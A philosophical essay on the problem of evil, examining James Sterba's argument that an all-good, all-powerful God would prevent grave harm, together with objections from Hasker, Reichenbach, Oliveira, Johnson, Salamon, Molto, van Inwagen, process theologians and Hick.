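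## Whose freedom counts when one person attacks another?

An attack also takes away the victim's freedom. If a man locks a woman in his cellar, she can't go home, see her friends or do almost anything else she wants. An observer that leaves the man alone out of respect for freedom protects his freedom but not hers.

In *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019), the political philosopher James Sterba turns this point into an argument against the existence of God. Sterba spent twelve years in a religious order and became an atheist only after accepting a grant to apply ethics and political philosophy to the problem of evil. Dozens of philosophers have tried to undercut his argument, and he says he will happily give up atheism if anyone succeeds.

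### Counting freedoms and weighing them

Sterba calls a freedom *significant* if a just state would want to protect it because it secures people's fundamental interests. Freedom from assault is significant in this sense. Freedom to assault somebody is not, and Sterba says that no one should have it. (An attacker does have significant freedom in Plantinga's sense.)

Oliveira (2022), in *Defending the Free Will Defense*, calls situations like the one in the cellar *zero-sum freedom cases*. Somebody loses a freedom whatever the observer does, so the observer can't be neutral by staying out. Sterba reasons the same way about poverty. If the rich are free to spend their surplus on luxuries, the poor are not free to take from it what they need to live. A state has to choose between these freedoms, and Sterba sides with the poor. Many people who disagree with him about poverty would still agree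 with him about assault.

Suppose a man with a gun plans to shut five people in a shop and beat them. If the observer stays out, the attacker keeps his freedom to carry out the plan, and five people lose their freedom from assault. If the observer jams the gun and opens the back door, the attacker loses that freedom and the five people keep theirs. Counting freedoms this way favors intervention by five to one.

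But the result depends on how we count. The man's freedom to beat five people might count as five freedoms, one for each victim, which would make it a tie. And if five men attacked one shopkeeper, the count would favor the attackers, though no decent state would let them beat him just because they outnumbered him.

Sterba therefore needs to weigh freedoms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the freedom to beat someone has a weight of 1 and the freedom from a beating has a weight of 100. With one attacker and five victims, staying out preserves at most 5 and loses 500. With five attackers and one victim, it preserves 5 and loses 100. Intervention protects more freedom in both cases as long as the victim's freedom weighs more than five times as much as the attacker's, so the exact weights hardly matter here. If the freedom to beat people has no weight, intervention is better however many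 attackers there are.

There are good reasons for weights like these. Someone who dies or is seriously injured loses most of her other freedoms too, while an attacker who fails can still do almost anything else. Sterba also keeps the attacker's loss small by having God block only the final stage of a grave wrong, just before the harm reaches the victim. God would not interfere with lesser wrongs, or with what people imagine, intend or begin to do. The man in the shop could still plan the attack, buy the gun and walk in.

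One of Sterba's real cases is the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student whom two men beat and left to die in Wyoming in 1998. Sterba can find no gain in freedom from allowing the murder that would match what Shepard lost. In a passage Oliveira quotes, he argues that God could have reduced the evil in the world "by increasing the significant freedom in the world", so freedom cannot be God's reason for allowing it.

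### What a just state would do

Sterba models God's duties on those of an ideally just and powerful state. Such a state restricts would-be attackers to protect their victims. It doesn't try to stop every wrong, because policing every insult would take away important freedoms, and it leaves people alone if they never act on their wicked thoughts. Sterba argues that God, who knows more and can do more, should do at least as much as this state to protect victims.

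The philosopher Mark Johnston compares God to parents in a way that seems to excuse God. A sixteen-year-old buys a baseball bat and uses it to give a schoolmate permanent brain damage while a teacher watches. Johnston says the teacher permitted the attack, but the parents permitted only their son's freedom from close supervision. Sterba (2023), in *Forty Contributors*, agrees, but asks us to imagine the parents standing next to the teacher during the attack. Their earlier decision to trust their son would not excuse them for just watching, and an all-knowing God, who is aware of every attack as it happens, is in the same position.

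Hasker (2020), in *James Sterba's New Argument from Evil*, thinks God is too unlike a state for Sterba's comparison to prove much. We don't expect a secular state to take charge of its citizens' spiritual growth, and we would be foolish to give any government God's power. But Hasker admits that power would not corrupt God. Since we limit the police largely because they make mistakes and abuse their position, this second difference helps Sterba.

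In *God, Moral Requirements, and the Limits of Freedom*, Ekstrom (2021) points out another difference, which is that God decides what people are like, while a state has to deal with them as they are. She asks why a perfect being would make people who want to do horrific things and then stop them at the last moment. This is a fair objection to the policy Sterba recommends, but it doesn't help believers, because a creator that could have prevented the wish to torture has even less excuse for allowing the torture.

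### Three requirements and four kinds of goods

Sterba bases God's duties on the *Pauline Principle*, the rule from Saint Paul's letter to the Romans that one should never do evil so that good may come of it. Sterba extends it to *allowing* evil, because he thinks that letting someone suffer grave harm one could easily prevent is as bad as inflicting it.

He accepts some exceptions. We may step on someone's foot to get off a crowded train, because the harm is trivial. We may also stop a depressed friend from killing himself by telling a lie that we can easily put right. More controversially, we may do harm if this is the only way to prevent much greater harm to innocent people. For instance, a captor might threaten to shoot twenty civilians unless a visitor shoots one of them. God would never need this last exception, because God could save all twenty civilians.

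From the principle Sterba derives three requirements that he thinks have no exceptions at all. In plain words, they are:

1. Prevention: stop the grave harm that a wrong action would cause if you can do so easily and without violating anyone's rights.
2. Preference: don't allow such harm just to give people goods that they would morally prefer not to have.
3. Alternatives: don't allow such harm to give people goods they have no right to, when there are countless acceptable ways of giving them those goods.

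The requirements are meant to cover every good for which God could allow an attack. Sterba sorts these goods by whether we have a right to them and whether they depend on someone's serious wrongdoing.

| | Does not depend on serious wrongdoing | Depends on serious wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| We have a right to it | Freedom from brutal assault | Medical care after an assault |
| We have no right to it | The chance to be friends with God | The chance to comfort a rape victim |

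The prevention requirement covers freedom from assault. The alternatives requirement covers friendship with God, which Sterba thinks God could offer without permitting torture. The preference requirement rules out permitting wrongdoing to provide either of the two goods that depend on it. An injured woman has a right to a doctor, but she would rather someone had stopped the attack. A decent person would rather there had been no rape than have the chance to comfort the victim. Sterba says even a wrongdoer who later repents would morally prefer that God had blocked the harm.

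His argument then has five steps:

1. Assume that there is an all-good, all-powerful God.
2. Such a God would necessarily meet the three requirements.
3. If God met them, no wrong action would cause grave harm with God's permission.
4. Wrong actions cause grave harm all around us.
5. So there is no all-good, all-powerful God.

Mackie claimed that a good being eliminates all evil as far as it can, but that claim is easy to deny. Sterba claims only that a good being blocks the worst results of wrongdoing. Plantinga's answer to Mackie doesn't obviously work against Sterba's claim, since God could block those results even if everyone suffered from transworld depravity.

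### Does everyone have a right to protection?

Hasker denies that the prevention requirement holds without exception. He imagines a dictator who starts a war of conquest, causes enormous suffering and loses. An angry mob surrounds his palace. The requirement seems to give the dictator a right to be carried off to a life of luxury by anyone who can easily do it. Sterba replies that the dictator has no right to escape a punishment he deserves. But in that case, Hasker says, the requirement applies only after somebody shows that a person has a right to protection, which makes it nearly useless in an argument against God.

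Hasker is right that we can't tell from the requirement alone who deserves protection. But in many cases nobody doubts the victim's right to it, as when a stranger is about to torture a small child. Sterba claims that God would never allow such harm, so he needs only one case like this.

### Would God have to remove every evil?

Bruce Reichenbach argues in *On James Sterba's Refutation of Theistic Arguments to Justify Suffering* (2021) that God could not limit intervention to grave wrongs. He imagines a scale on which the worst evils are at level 7. Once God had removed these, evils at level 6 would be the worst anyone knew, and God would have the same reason to remove them, and then those at level 5. Eventually God would manage every event, and people would have no reason to help each other and no chance to become better. Because God's actions would replace natural laws, people also could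 not learn what their own actions lead to, and so would lack the knowledge they need to make moral choices.

Jones (2022), in *Sterba's Problem of Evil vs. Sterba's Problem of Specificity*, similarly accuses Sterba of a sorites-type paradox, like the puzzle of how many grains make a heap. He adds that Sterba himself used this kind of problem against moral relativism.

A blurred boundary still leaves clear cases, and laws often draw lines across blurred boundaries. Our standard for which evils are the worst also wouldn't shift as easily as Reichenbach suggests. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams defines a *horrendous evil* as one so bad that it gives reason to doubt whether the life of the person involved can be worth living. Removing torture would not make a broken arm horrendous. If God blocked only horrendous evils, people would still cut and burn themselves and each other, and would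 learn what knives and fires do.

Sterba answers Reichenbach with what he calls limited intervention. Suppose kidnappers seize a boy in the street, and a woman nearby could scream or pull him away. If she tries, God makes sure she succeeds. If she does nothing, God arranges for the police to stop the car later because of a broken taillight. The boy survives, but the woman could have spared him some time in terror, so people would still have a reason to act.

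Hasker thinks God would still face a problem. If the terror is bad enough for the boy to have a right to protection from it, God has violated his right. If it isn't, the woman had little reason to act, and God is running "a sort of moral kindergarten" where nobody ever gets badly hurt. Sterba has since reworded his requirements to avoid this objection. The alternatives requirement now mentions only horrendous harm, while the older version also covered harm that was merely "significant". This seems to solve Hasker's problem, because kidnappers could still hold children for hours, and the boy's terror can be serious enough to give the woman a strong reason to act without being horrendous.

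It does not solve a problem that Reichenbach raises. If God lets the boy suffer so that the woman has a chance to become a better person, God is allowing evil so that good may come of it, which the Pauline Principle forbids. Sterba can reply that the harm is trivial or easy to repair, but this is often untrue. In another of Sterba's examples, a bystander on the coast of Ghana fails to stop traders from loading captives onto a slave ship, and God has the French navy bring the ship back. He describes the captives as "a bit traumatized, but otherwise unharmed". Reichenbach has visited the Cape Coast slave castles, where captives waited in total darkness with filth up to their knees, and he finds that description hard to accept.

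So Sterba can't easily keep both the Pauline Principle and limited intervention. But this doesn't help believers much, because if it is wrong to let kidnappers hold a boy for an hour for the sake of a bystander's character, it is much worse to let them kill him for the same reason.

Sterba doesn't think the learning argument is a problem for his view either. He says that if a just state became so good at stopping torture that nobody could seriously plan it any more, its good citizens would not complain that the state had gone too far. His reply is as convincing for torture as it is for massacres.

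### Could victims accept their suffering later?

Marilie Coetsee's *In Answer to the Pauline Principle* (2022) suggests that victims might one day reasonably consent to what happened to them. After death, they would learn that God could not have secured some greater good, or prevented some greater evil, without allowing their suffering, and God would comfort them in heaven. Coetsee proposes that the greater good might be a morally important kind of free will.

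Sterba replies that the greatest good God could give people is the chance to be friends with God. He argues that an all-powerful God must be free to offer this without letting anyone suffer horrors first. Victims in heaven would know this, so it would be unreasonable for them to consent to what they suffered. Sterba adds that God could not use horrors to get people to turn to him either, because they would be accepting his friendship under pressure.

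This is a good answer if friendship with God is the reason for the suffering. It is less successful against Coetsee's own suggestion, since God might be able to offer friendship without allowing horrors, but be unable to protect some valuable kind of free will without allowing them. Even then, it matters who benefits from the suffering. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the operation is for the patient's sake and the patient would probably agree to it. A child whose suffering protects her torturer's free will is suffering mostly for other people. She may forgive God for this, and even be glad to have helped, but nobody could assume beforehand that she would.

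### Might God have less right to intervene than a state?

A critic could accept everything Sterba says about states and still deny that it applies to God. The critic could apply the Pauline Principle to restraint, arguing that restraining someone is a kind of evil that needs a justification. People usually have one, because they can't undo the harm the attacker would cause. A teacher watching two children fight has to step in before one suffers an injury she can't repair. But if God can repair every injury, and give every victim a life as good as it would have been without the attack, God may lack that justification. God would then have to respect an attacker's freedom even though a policeman need not.

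Sterba's account of preferences answers this question fairly well. He says victims would rather have escaped the harm than have a right to compensation for it, and this remains true even if the compensation is perfect. If a hospital could heal every stab wound without a scar, we would still expect people to stop stabbings. The victim would have felt the knife, and it is hard to see why the attacker should have the freedom to make her feel it.

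Another argument for denying God the powers of a state appeals to consent. If aliens replaced our governments with their own, we could object even if their laws were excellent, because we hadn't consented to their rule. Any being powerful enough to block every serious wrong would in effect be ruling the world. Sterba thinks we accept this kind of power in superheroes, even though nobody elected them. According to Reichenbach, he compares God to Superman and Wonder Woman, who restrain villains to protect their victims' freedom.

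The comparison works for murder and torture, because almost every society already forbids them and the victims would welcome help. It works much less well if Superman redistributes wealth, because people disagree about what economic justice requires, and a being that imposed its own answer would be governing them. So the need for consent limits what an advanced being may do, but the being may still stop the man with the gun, because the five people in the shop have not agreed to let him beat them.

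### Saving one victim or choosing a whole world

Oliveira is not a believer, but he defends Plantinga against Sterba. He first argues that Sterba confuses two kinds of freedom by counting his own "significant freedoms" among those that Plantinga cares about. Freedom from assault is the absence of a harm, while Plantinga's significant freedom is a power to choose between right and wrong. Plantinga already counts the lack of freedom from assault as an evil when he weighs free choice against evil, so on this view Sterba has only given that evil a new name.

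That is true, but the new name is useful because it shows that an observer can't defend letting the woman in the cellar suffer just by saying it values freedom.

Oliveira's more important objection is that Sterba compares an attacker's freedom with his victim's, when God has to compare whole worlds. Stopping an attack changes whom people meet and what choices they face, and those changes lead to others. If there are facts about what everyone would freely do, as Plantinga assumes, it is possible that every rescue would lead to a much worse world. God could then be right not to save the five people in the shop, even though their freedom matters far more than the gunman's.

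Sterba answers that God can always intervene again, so a rescue leads to disaster only if God stays out the next time. If God saves the five people and one of them later tries to poison her husband, God can stop the poisoning too. Similarly, he says an intervener should first protect people from mistreatment and then, if they go on to mistreat others, restrain them if necessary.

This makes Oliveira's possibility much less likely but doesn't quite rule it out. Perhaps so many later interventions would be needed that people would lose most of their power to choose between right and wrong. Oliveira thinks Plantinga's claims are false and that the evil in the world is good evidence against God. He insists only that the claims could be true, which is enough to answer a charge of logical contradiction.

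### Has Sterba found a contradiction?

Bruce Russell, who has himself long argued that the evil in the world makes God's existence improbable, thinks Sterba's principles need changing (*A Dilemma for Sterba*, 2022). He says the revised argument would have to claim that no good logically requires God to allow horrendous harm, which is harder to establish than the claim that the world contains excessive, unnecessary suffering. In his view, Sterba is left with either an unsound logical argument or a weak argument from evidence.

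Sterba replies that Russell misunderstands the alternatives requirement, which is supposed to hold without exception. It does seem to hold without exception, because it applies only when God has countless acceptable ways of providing a good, but someone still has to show that God has them. Sterba also argues that God would be weaker than we are if logic could stop God from preventing a harm that we fail to prevent only because we lack the means. This argument works for ordinary rescues, since saving everyone involves no contradiction, but it fails for any good that logically requires allowing harm, because nobody else could provide that good without allowing harm either.

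The freedom to do grave harm, if it is a good at all, is one that God can't give people while always being ready to block the harm. People could have this freedom and never use it, so it doesn't depend on actual wrongdoing, and the preference requirement doesn't obviously rule it out. Nor are there countless other ways of providing it. Sterba's better reply is that this freedom is worth far less than what victims lose because of it. This moral judgment is very plausible, but it is harder to prove than a contradiction.

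Richard Swinburne rejects this judgment. As Ekstrom explains, he thinks free will is more valuable when people can use it to do dreadful things. Swinburne (2023), in *Response to Papers Critiquing "God's Moral Goodness"*, also accepts that any theodicy must meet a demanding test by showing that every evil is logically necessary for some comparable good. He argues that we can often settle disagreements about which things are good by adjusting our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit. He and Sterba published a book-length debate in 2024, and neither has convinced the field as a whole. *A Divine Love Theodicy*, one later defense of God published on a Christian apologetics site, claims to satisfy all of Sterba's requirements.

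Erik Wielenberg's verdict in *Sterba's Logical Argument from Evil and the God Who Walks Away* (2022) seems the fairest so far. He thinks that Sterba's argument is not decisive as it stands, but that believers can answer a revised version only by accepting something deeply at odds with commonsense morality.

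## Can a rule of never intervening be justified?

A being that rescues some people has to explain why it did not rescue the others. Suppose an observer cures a girl of a fever but lets the boy next door die of the same illness. His parents can reasonably ask what was different about him. If the observer had never cured anyone, and had a good reason never to, it could give every grieving parent the same explanation. People can also plan around a fixed rule, which is partly why some writers would like a superintelligence to work through stable rules.

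Salamon (2021), in *The Sovereignty of Humanity and Social Responsibility for Evil Prevention*, says that believers who think God sometimes intervenes have no good answer for parents like these, and that Sterba's argument succeeds against such believers. *Personalistic Theism, Divine Embodiment, and a Problem of Evil* discusses the "not-even-once principle" that Philip Clayton and Steven Knapp defended in 2011. According to this principle, God never relieves suffering because doing so even once would make him responsible for doing so every time, and constant relief would do harm.

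The first rescue probably wouldn't create the responsibility. If Singer is right, an observer that can easily cure the boy already has a duty to cure him, whatever it did for the girl. Consistency isn't enough to justify the rule. A surgeon who refuses to operate on anyone is consistent, but patients she could have saved still die. The rule needs a reason that is good enough for the worst cases as well as the mild ones.

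### A Prime Directive for God

In *God's Prime Directive*, the philosopher David Kyle Johnson (2022) applies *Star Trek*'s rule of non-interference to God. Without defending theism himself, he wants to build a free will defense that can answer Sterba and then see what a believer would have to accept to use it.

Under Johnson's rule, God never interferes with what people freely do or with its effects, however terrible. The rule forbids giving a murderer a flat tire or the young Hitler a heart attack. God keeps it because he sees that not interfering is always best, not because anyone imposes it on him.

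A rule of never intervening is hard to justify because it is hard to explain why not intervening would always be best. A starship crew can say that it doesn't know what a rescue might lead to, but an all-knowing God can't. Johnson calls it special pleading to suppose that God knows every rescue would make things worse, since some would presumably turn out well and others badly. If each of ten rescues could make things either better or worse, there are 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, and in only one of them do all ten rescues make things worse. The combinations need not be equally likely, but we would need a reason that connects the cases to expect that one.

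Johnson also rejects the idea that freedom is too valuable to restrict. He compares it to valuing political liberty so highly that one becomes an anarchist, even though liberty needs some restrictions to survive. He looks instead for a reason never to intervene in the nature of libertarian free will.

Johnson begins with a thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. A device in a man's brain monitors his decisions. It does nothing if he decides to do a certain thing, but if he is about to decide otherwise, it makes him do the thing anyway. Some libertarians about free will reply that this device is impossible, because the man must have started to decide before it could detect anything, and starting to decide already makes him responsible. Johnson suggests that God might likewise be unable to block only the evil choices, since he could not tell that a choice was going to be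 evil until the person had made it.

God could still let people choose and then stop the harm. To rule this out, Johnson supposes that free will is so fragile that any divine interference would destroy it, even interference only with the consequences of a choice. The support for this is the learning argument, according to which people would lose the ability to choose evil if they saw that it always failed. Johnson admits it is hard to know whether free will is this fragile. Governments regularly interfere with people's choices without destroying their free will, though governments don't have unlimited power. He concludes only that the view is defensible.

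Even that seems generous, since the learning argument was only a reason not to block every attack. If Hitler had died of a natural heart attack at twenty, nobody would think that his death had ended human free will. It is hard to believe that free will would have ended if God had caused the same heart attack and no one could tell. Hitler would have lost all his later choices, but he would have lost them in a natural heart attack too.

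If free will were that fragile, however, God would have a reply to Sterba, who says God would never face a choice like that of the captor's visitor. God would have to choose between a world with no free will, and so no moral good, and one where he leaves people free and tolerates whatever they do.

### Did God hand over the earth?

Salamon gives a reason for the rule that doesn't depend on fragility. In an oration of 1486, the Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola has God tell Adam that he has no fixed nature and may shape himself into something beastlike or divine. Salamon takes this to mean that God handed sovereignty over the earth to humanity. A sovereign state may not govern inside another state's borders, so God may not intervene on earth. Salamon adds that humanity could develop in many good ways, and that a God who intervened would be choosing among them for us.

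On this view, God gave sovereignty to humanity as a whole, not to each person, and some people never get much of it. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, a serf boy accidentally hurts the paw of his master's favorite hound, and the master has his dogs tear the boy to pieces in front of his mother. Salamon finds in Dostoyevsky's Russian Orthodox Christianity the idea that people are not really separate selves, and that the aim of life is to become part of one another. If so, the good in some people's lives may defeat the evil in others'. But he admits it is hard to believe that the boy consented to his death. He answers that God never decided to permit this particular death, because God does not decide case by case.

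But God chose to hand over the earth, and must at least have known that some people might behave like this master. The boy also gained very little from humanity's sovereignty, since his master exercised it. Salamon argues that, besides calling off the dogs, Sterba's God would have to abolish the serfdom that made the master what he was, and eventually surround everyone with perfect people. Salamon's conclusion might follow if God had to prevent every evil character from forming, but Sterba only asks God to stop the dogs.

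Salamon says that evil has so many social causes that nobody can state precisely who is responsible for what. Johnson objects that God could not then hold individuals responsible for their sins, and that forgiving them would make no sense. Salamon could reply that responsibility can be real without being precise, since a court can convict the master without working out how much of the blame belongs to serfdom.

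Sovereignty is an especially poor reason for not stopping diseases. Salamon argues that as medicine improves, humanity becomes responsible for the diseases it could prevent, so natural evils gradually become moral ones. This is plausible for malaria today, but people had no means of stopping the plague in 1348, so God would not have been taking over a human responsibility by stopping it.

### Police on the wrong side of the border

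Molto (2022), in *Human Sovereignty and the Logical Problem of Evil*, keeps the idea of sovereignty but drops Dostoyevsky, whose ideas he thinks weaken the argument. He offers only a defense, so his story only has to be possible. Sterba compares God to a state protecting its own citizens, but Molto thinks God is more like a foreign state. He says American police should not systematically prevent crime in Canada, even if they were certain to succeed and nobody else would be hurt.

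In Molto's story, God creates humanity as a single sovereign body with a right against outside interference. Under Sterba's prevention requirement, God must stop grave harm only when he can do so without violating anyone's rights. If "anyone" includes humanity as a whole, God can meet the requirement and still allow terrible crimes. Molto doesn't think it matters that God made humanity, because Britain has to respect Canada's sovereignty even though the British Parliament created Canada by law in 1867.

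This right has exceptions, so Molto's God can work some miracles. Molto stipulates that God makes the best possible set of exceptions. Johnson doesn't discuss this version, but he argues that if God sometimes interferes with free will, no one can explain why he did nothing to stop the Holocaust. Molto answers that anyone who relies on particular events like the Holocaust is no longer making a purely logical argument against God. He is right, but an argument from evidence can still be very good.

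Sterba objects to Salamon that good people, and even repentant wrongdoers, would prefer God to prevent horrors, and this objection applies here too. Molto replies that a people can want help without having given up its right to be left alone. He imagines a poor democracy about to hold a referendum on becoming the protectorate of a richer neighbor. Even if perfectly accurate polls show that most people will vote yes, the neighbor has to wait for the vote. Molto suggests that humanity may never have properly asked for God's protection, and that more people may need to pray for miracles.

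The neighbor in this example can wait because a vote is coming and nobody will die in the meantime. But nobody has told humanity how to hold such a vote. And if a woman is screaming for help while a man strangles her, we don't usually wait for the rest of her country to vote before helping her.

In a footnote, Molto grants that we may feel differently about a police officer at the border who could shoot a murderer on the other side before he killed a family of five. He sets the case aside because it is about what an individual should do, and his argument is about governments. But the case is a bigger problem for his argument than he allows, because God seems much more like the officer than like a government. The United States has good reason to keep its police out of Canada, where there are already police and where a foreign force might make mistakes or refuse to leave, but none of this would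 be a reason for God to let the family die.

### Does justice require God to stay out?

Elif Nur Balci defends a similar rule with ideas from the Mu'tazila, an early school of Islamic theology. In the passages that Johnson quotes, she says that God creates a general structure in which everyone can act, rather than giving individuals freedom for particular acts, and so he never prefers an attacker's freedom to his victim's. Balci accepts that this doesn't explain why God doesn't intervene in the structure. Her explanation is that God tests people and then rewards or punishes them, which is just only if they acted with complete freedom and without interruption.

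The Quran gives this condition some support. *Evil and Responsibility in the Quran* cites verses on religious obligation and judgment that suggest people are genuinely free, but also others that suggest God determines what happens.

Johnson objects that no decent person would allow a murder in order to punish the murderer. He also thinks eternal punishment for a finite crime could not be just. Balci denies that God allows evil for the sake of punishing it, because she sees freedom and justice as complementary gifts, neither of which causes the other. But Johnson points out that God could reward good people without her rule of complete non-interference, by leaving their good choices alone and interfering only with evil ones, so the rule adds only the chance to punish.

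Balci's best reply is that people who could only choose well would not have been tested. This is reasonable, but a test of character requires a free choice, not a victim's death. God could jam a man's gun and still judge him for pulling the trigger. In *Forty Contributors*, Sterba adds that the test has to be fair to everyone who takes it. If an attacker leaves a child disabled and in pain for life, she loses much of the freedom she needs to show what kind of person she is.

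### Miracles, prayer and the end of history

*Deism* is the view that God created the universe but does not interfere in it. A God who never interferes with free choices is close to the God of deism, though Johnson thinks such a God could still care about people and could perform a miracle if it left free choices alone. Salamon argues that deists also deny revelation and think of God as absent, while the God he describes can be present in people's minds and inspire them.

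Johnson thinks believers would nevertheless lose most of their religion. God could not have hardened Pharaoh's heart or led the Israelites out of Egypt, and he could not reveal himself to prophets. He might become human and influence others as any human does. But he could not claim to be divine or prove it with miracles, so the Gospels would have to be gross exaggerations.

Under such a rule, *petitionary prayer*, or asking God for something, would be almost useless. Someone who prays for a surgeon is usually asking God to guide the surgeon's hands, which the rule would forbid. Johnson thinks that even prayers about the weather would be pointless, because a God who can't puncture a murderer's tire can't send a storm to stop him. At most, people could ask God to whisper some vague encouragement.

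Believers would also have to give up much of *providence*, God's guidance of the world toward his purposes. If history depends entirely on what people choose, God can't be sure that it will turn out as he wants. Johnson considers whether God could foresee how every possible universe would freely develop, start the one he wanted, and then leave it alone. He argues that such foreknowledge is incompatible with libertarian freedom. If God did this, the rule would also no longer excuse him, because he would have chosen a history that he knew contained the Holocaust.

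The rule fits better with *open theism*, the view that God exists in time and does not know what people will freely do. Some open theists say he is still all-knowing, because nobody could know such things. This God could create free people without knowing how badly they would behave. He also would not know everything a rescue might lead to, so he could use the starship crew's excuse.

But he could not use it very often. As Johnson himself says, people can't see the future, yet they sometimes know that someone is about to do something evil, and they stop it. When the master sets his dogs on the boy, God doesn't need to predict anything. If the rescue later had some bad effect, he could intervene again. Open theists can therefore believe in a God who often intervenes, and many do.

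They are also a controversial minority. Johnson mentions a vote on whether to expel the open theist John Sanders from the Evangelical Theological Society. A majority voted to expel him, but it fell short of the two-thirds required.

Johnson concludes that the rule makes God logically compatible with horrendous evil, but that most theists can't use it. They would have to deny things about scripture, prayer and God's sovereignty that they believe largely because they believe in God. He has argued something similar about natural evil, where he thinks the only solution is that someone other than God made our universe, perhaps as a computer simulation, which theists don't accept either.

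This is a good argument against the typical believer, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Salamon needs only one respectable form of theism that doesn't require God to intervene, and he cites Orthodox theologians who share his view of how people are related to God and each other. The makers of a simulation would give up even less by following the rule, since they presumably never promised to answer prayers. For them, as for God, the rule's main weakness is moral, because neither fragile freedom nor sovereignty nor just punishment seems a good enough reason not to save the boy from the dogs.

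### If not never, how often?

Someone who finds "never" too strict has to say how often an advanced being should step in. Peter van Inwagen argues there is no exact answer. In his story, people who have turned away from God learn, partly through horrors, that they can't live well without him. They would not learn this if God prevented every horror, but they would learn it equally well if he prevented one more than he does. Van Inwagen thinks this holds however many horrors God has already prevented, so there is no smallest number of horrors that would serve God's purpose.

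Van Inwagen's claim that one fewer horror would never make a difference can't be strictly true. If a million horrors were enough, we could subtract one a million times and conclude that none were needed. His point is more plausible if we think of the boundary between enough and too few as blurred. A judge who sentences a man to ten years in prison could take off a day without making the sentence less effective, but she has to stop somewhere, and she doesn't wrong him by choosing a round number.

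If this is right, it is an important reply to Sterba and others. God may have done nothing wrong even if a victim can truthfully say, "You could have saved me and lost nothing."

But an arbitrary line can still be far too high. A town can't prove that the speed limit outside its school should be 20 miles an hour rather than 19 or 21, but 120 would clearly be too high. Suppose that 1,000 horrors a year would certainly be enough for God's purpose, that ten would certainly be too few, and that there is no sharp boundary in between. God could then reasonably allow 1,000, or 900. If he allowed a million, at least 999,000 of them would be unnecessary.

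Van Inwagen therefore has to claim that the actual number of horrors is near the blurred boundary. He can say that, for all we know, God already prevents most of them. That is possible, but the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and it is hard to believe that the survivors would have learned noticeably less if it had killed a quarter.

Clarity alone does not justify a rule of never intervening. The rule is appealing partly because it leaves no borderline cases, but a rule of always intervening would be just as clear and would save everyone.

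### A God who can only persuade

In process theology, which the philosophers Alfred North Whitehead and Charles Hartshorne developed in the twentieth century, God needs no rule of never intervening. *Evil and Divine Power* (Burns, 2021) uses Hartshorne's version to answer Sterba. Hartshorne thought it was nonsense to say that God could do anything that could be done, because if God decided what a person did, it would not really be that person's action. In his view, God has the greatest power any being could have, but other beings have some power too. God influences everything that happens but doesn't determine any of it in detail. Hartshorne called this influence persuasion and compared it to the attraction of love or beauty.

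David Ray Griffin's God also persuades and cannot compel. The theologian Thomas Jay Oord says that "a benevolent being who can stop evil does stop it", and C4ORT's *God Isn’t Waiting for Your Cry for Help* applies this to prayer. If Oord is right, a good God could not by himself have stopped the evil we see, and he would not wait for people to ask before helping them.

Sterba thinks that a God like Hartshorne's would have to be either extremely immoral or extremely weak. If he could have stopped history's villains and didn't, he is worse than they were. If he couldn't, he is weaker than we are, because we sometimes can. Burns replies that God's power drives people to do good, and that this power is real and valuable. That may be so, but Sterba still has a point, because any adult who passes Singer's pond can pull the drowning child out, while the God of process theology needs someone to pass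 by and do it.

Hartshorne believed that God had ordered the world so that its opportunities were worth its risks, though he admitted that nobody could observe this. Burns makes the weaker claim that there is more good in the world than there would be without God's influence. Kenneth Pak objects to Griffin's version, arguing that a God with limited power can't guarantee that our lives have meaning, and so doesn't deserve worship. Hartshorne would answer that God deserves worship for his love. People similarly admire a doctor who does everything she can, even if her patient dies.

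An older civilization with ships and medicines couldn't give the same excuse, because it could do more than persuade. The excuse is incomplete even for God, since a God who can put ideas into people's minds should be able to warn them. He could make the neighbor uneasy enough to bolt his door before the attacker arrived. He could also have suggested to the doctors of 1348 that they look at rats and fleas. Process theologians can reply that God is always offering helpful thoughts that people often miss. But many people tried desperately to find the cause of the plague, and nobody identified the bacterium until 1894.

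## Could suffering serve a purpose that rescue would defeat?

If God had stopped the plague, nobody would have lost the freedom to murder or steal. Anyone who thinks God had a good reason to let it spread therefore needs a reason other than protecting that freedom. People might need hardship to grow, or they might need a world where the laws of nature are never suspended, even to save the sick. God might also have a reason that no human being can understand.

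Any reason for God to allow suffering has to explain why God could not achieve the same thing painlessly. Earp, in *God and the Problem of Evil*, agrees with Plantinga that a good God would have to allow evil if ultimate goodness required it. But a God who could, for example, give people immunity without the pain of a needle would seldom need to allow evil for the sake of some good.

### Growing through hardship

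Many people look back on an illness or a loss and feel that it made them kinder. The British philosopher John Hick made this thought central to his theodicy. In *The Problem of Evil*, Hick (1963) says he thinks people are unfinished, and that the world is a place of "soul-making" where they become better by struggling with real difficulties. He says skeptics treat people as finished creatures who only needed a pleasant home, as if God were a man building a cage for a pet. He takes the idea of soul-making from Irenaeus, a second-century bishop who taught that God made people in his image but that they have yet to grow into his likeness.

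Hick imagines a paradise without pain to show why the difficulties have to be real. Attacks always fail there, as in C. S. Lewis's world of soft beams, and accidents do no harm, so a child who falls from a height floats safely to the ground. Nobody needs to work, because idleness does no harm. Courage is pointless without danger, and so is generosity when nobody lacks anything. Hick concludes that this world, however pleasant, would be the worst possible one for making good people.

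Hick may be right about the paradise, but God could have made a world somewhere between that and ours. A world with toothache, broken legs and failed exams, but no leukemia, would still give people many chances to be brave and kind. Hick says that a world without our dangers would need others instead, but that doesn't show the others would have to be as bad. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before doctors eradicated it, and people do not seem to have become less brave or kind since then.

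In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), Hick argues that some suffering has to look undeserved and pointless if people are to feel compassion. If everyone knew that each illness was a just punishment, or was good for the patient, nobody would rush to help. The argument is ingenious, but anyone who accepted it would believe that the illness served a purpose, and so, by Hick's own reasoning, wouldn't rush to help. Compassion is also a strange reason for allowing a disease, because a compassionate person most wants the patient to get well.

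According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies*, Hick thinks that virtues people acquire by struggling are worth more than virtues God gives them, so God had a reason not to make everyone good from the start. But God never had to acquire his own virtues, and believers do not value his virtues any less.

### Would a visible rescue spoil the lesson?

Hick also thinks that people can grow only at an *epistemic distance* from God, which means that the world must not make God's existence obvious. *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* (1976) explains his argument that God wants a relationship of love and trust with people, which they can enter freely only if the world is ambiguous enough for them to doubt that he exists. Hick thinks that if God appeared in all his power, people would have no real choice about how to respond. God's existence would also be hard to doubt if he publicly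 pulled every drowning child out of the water.

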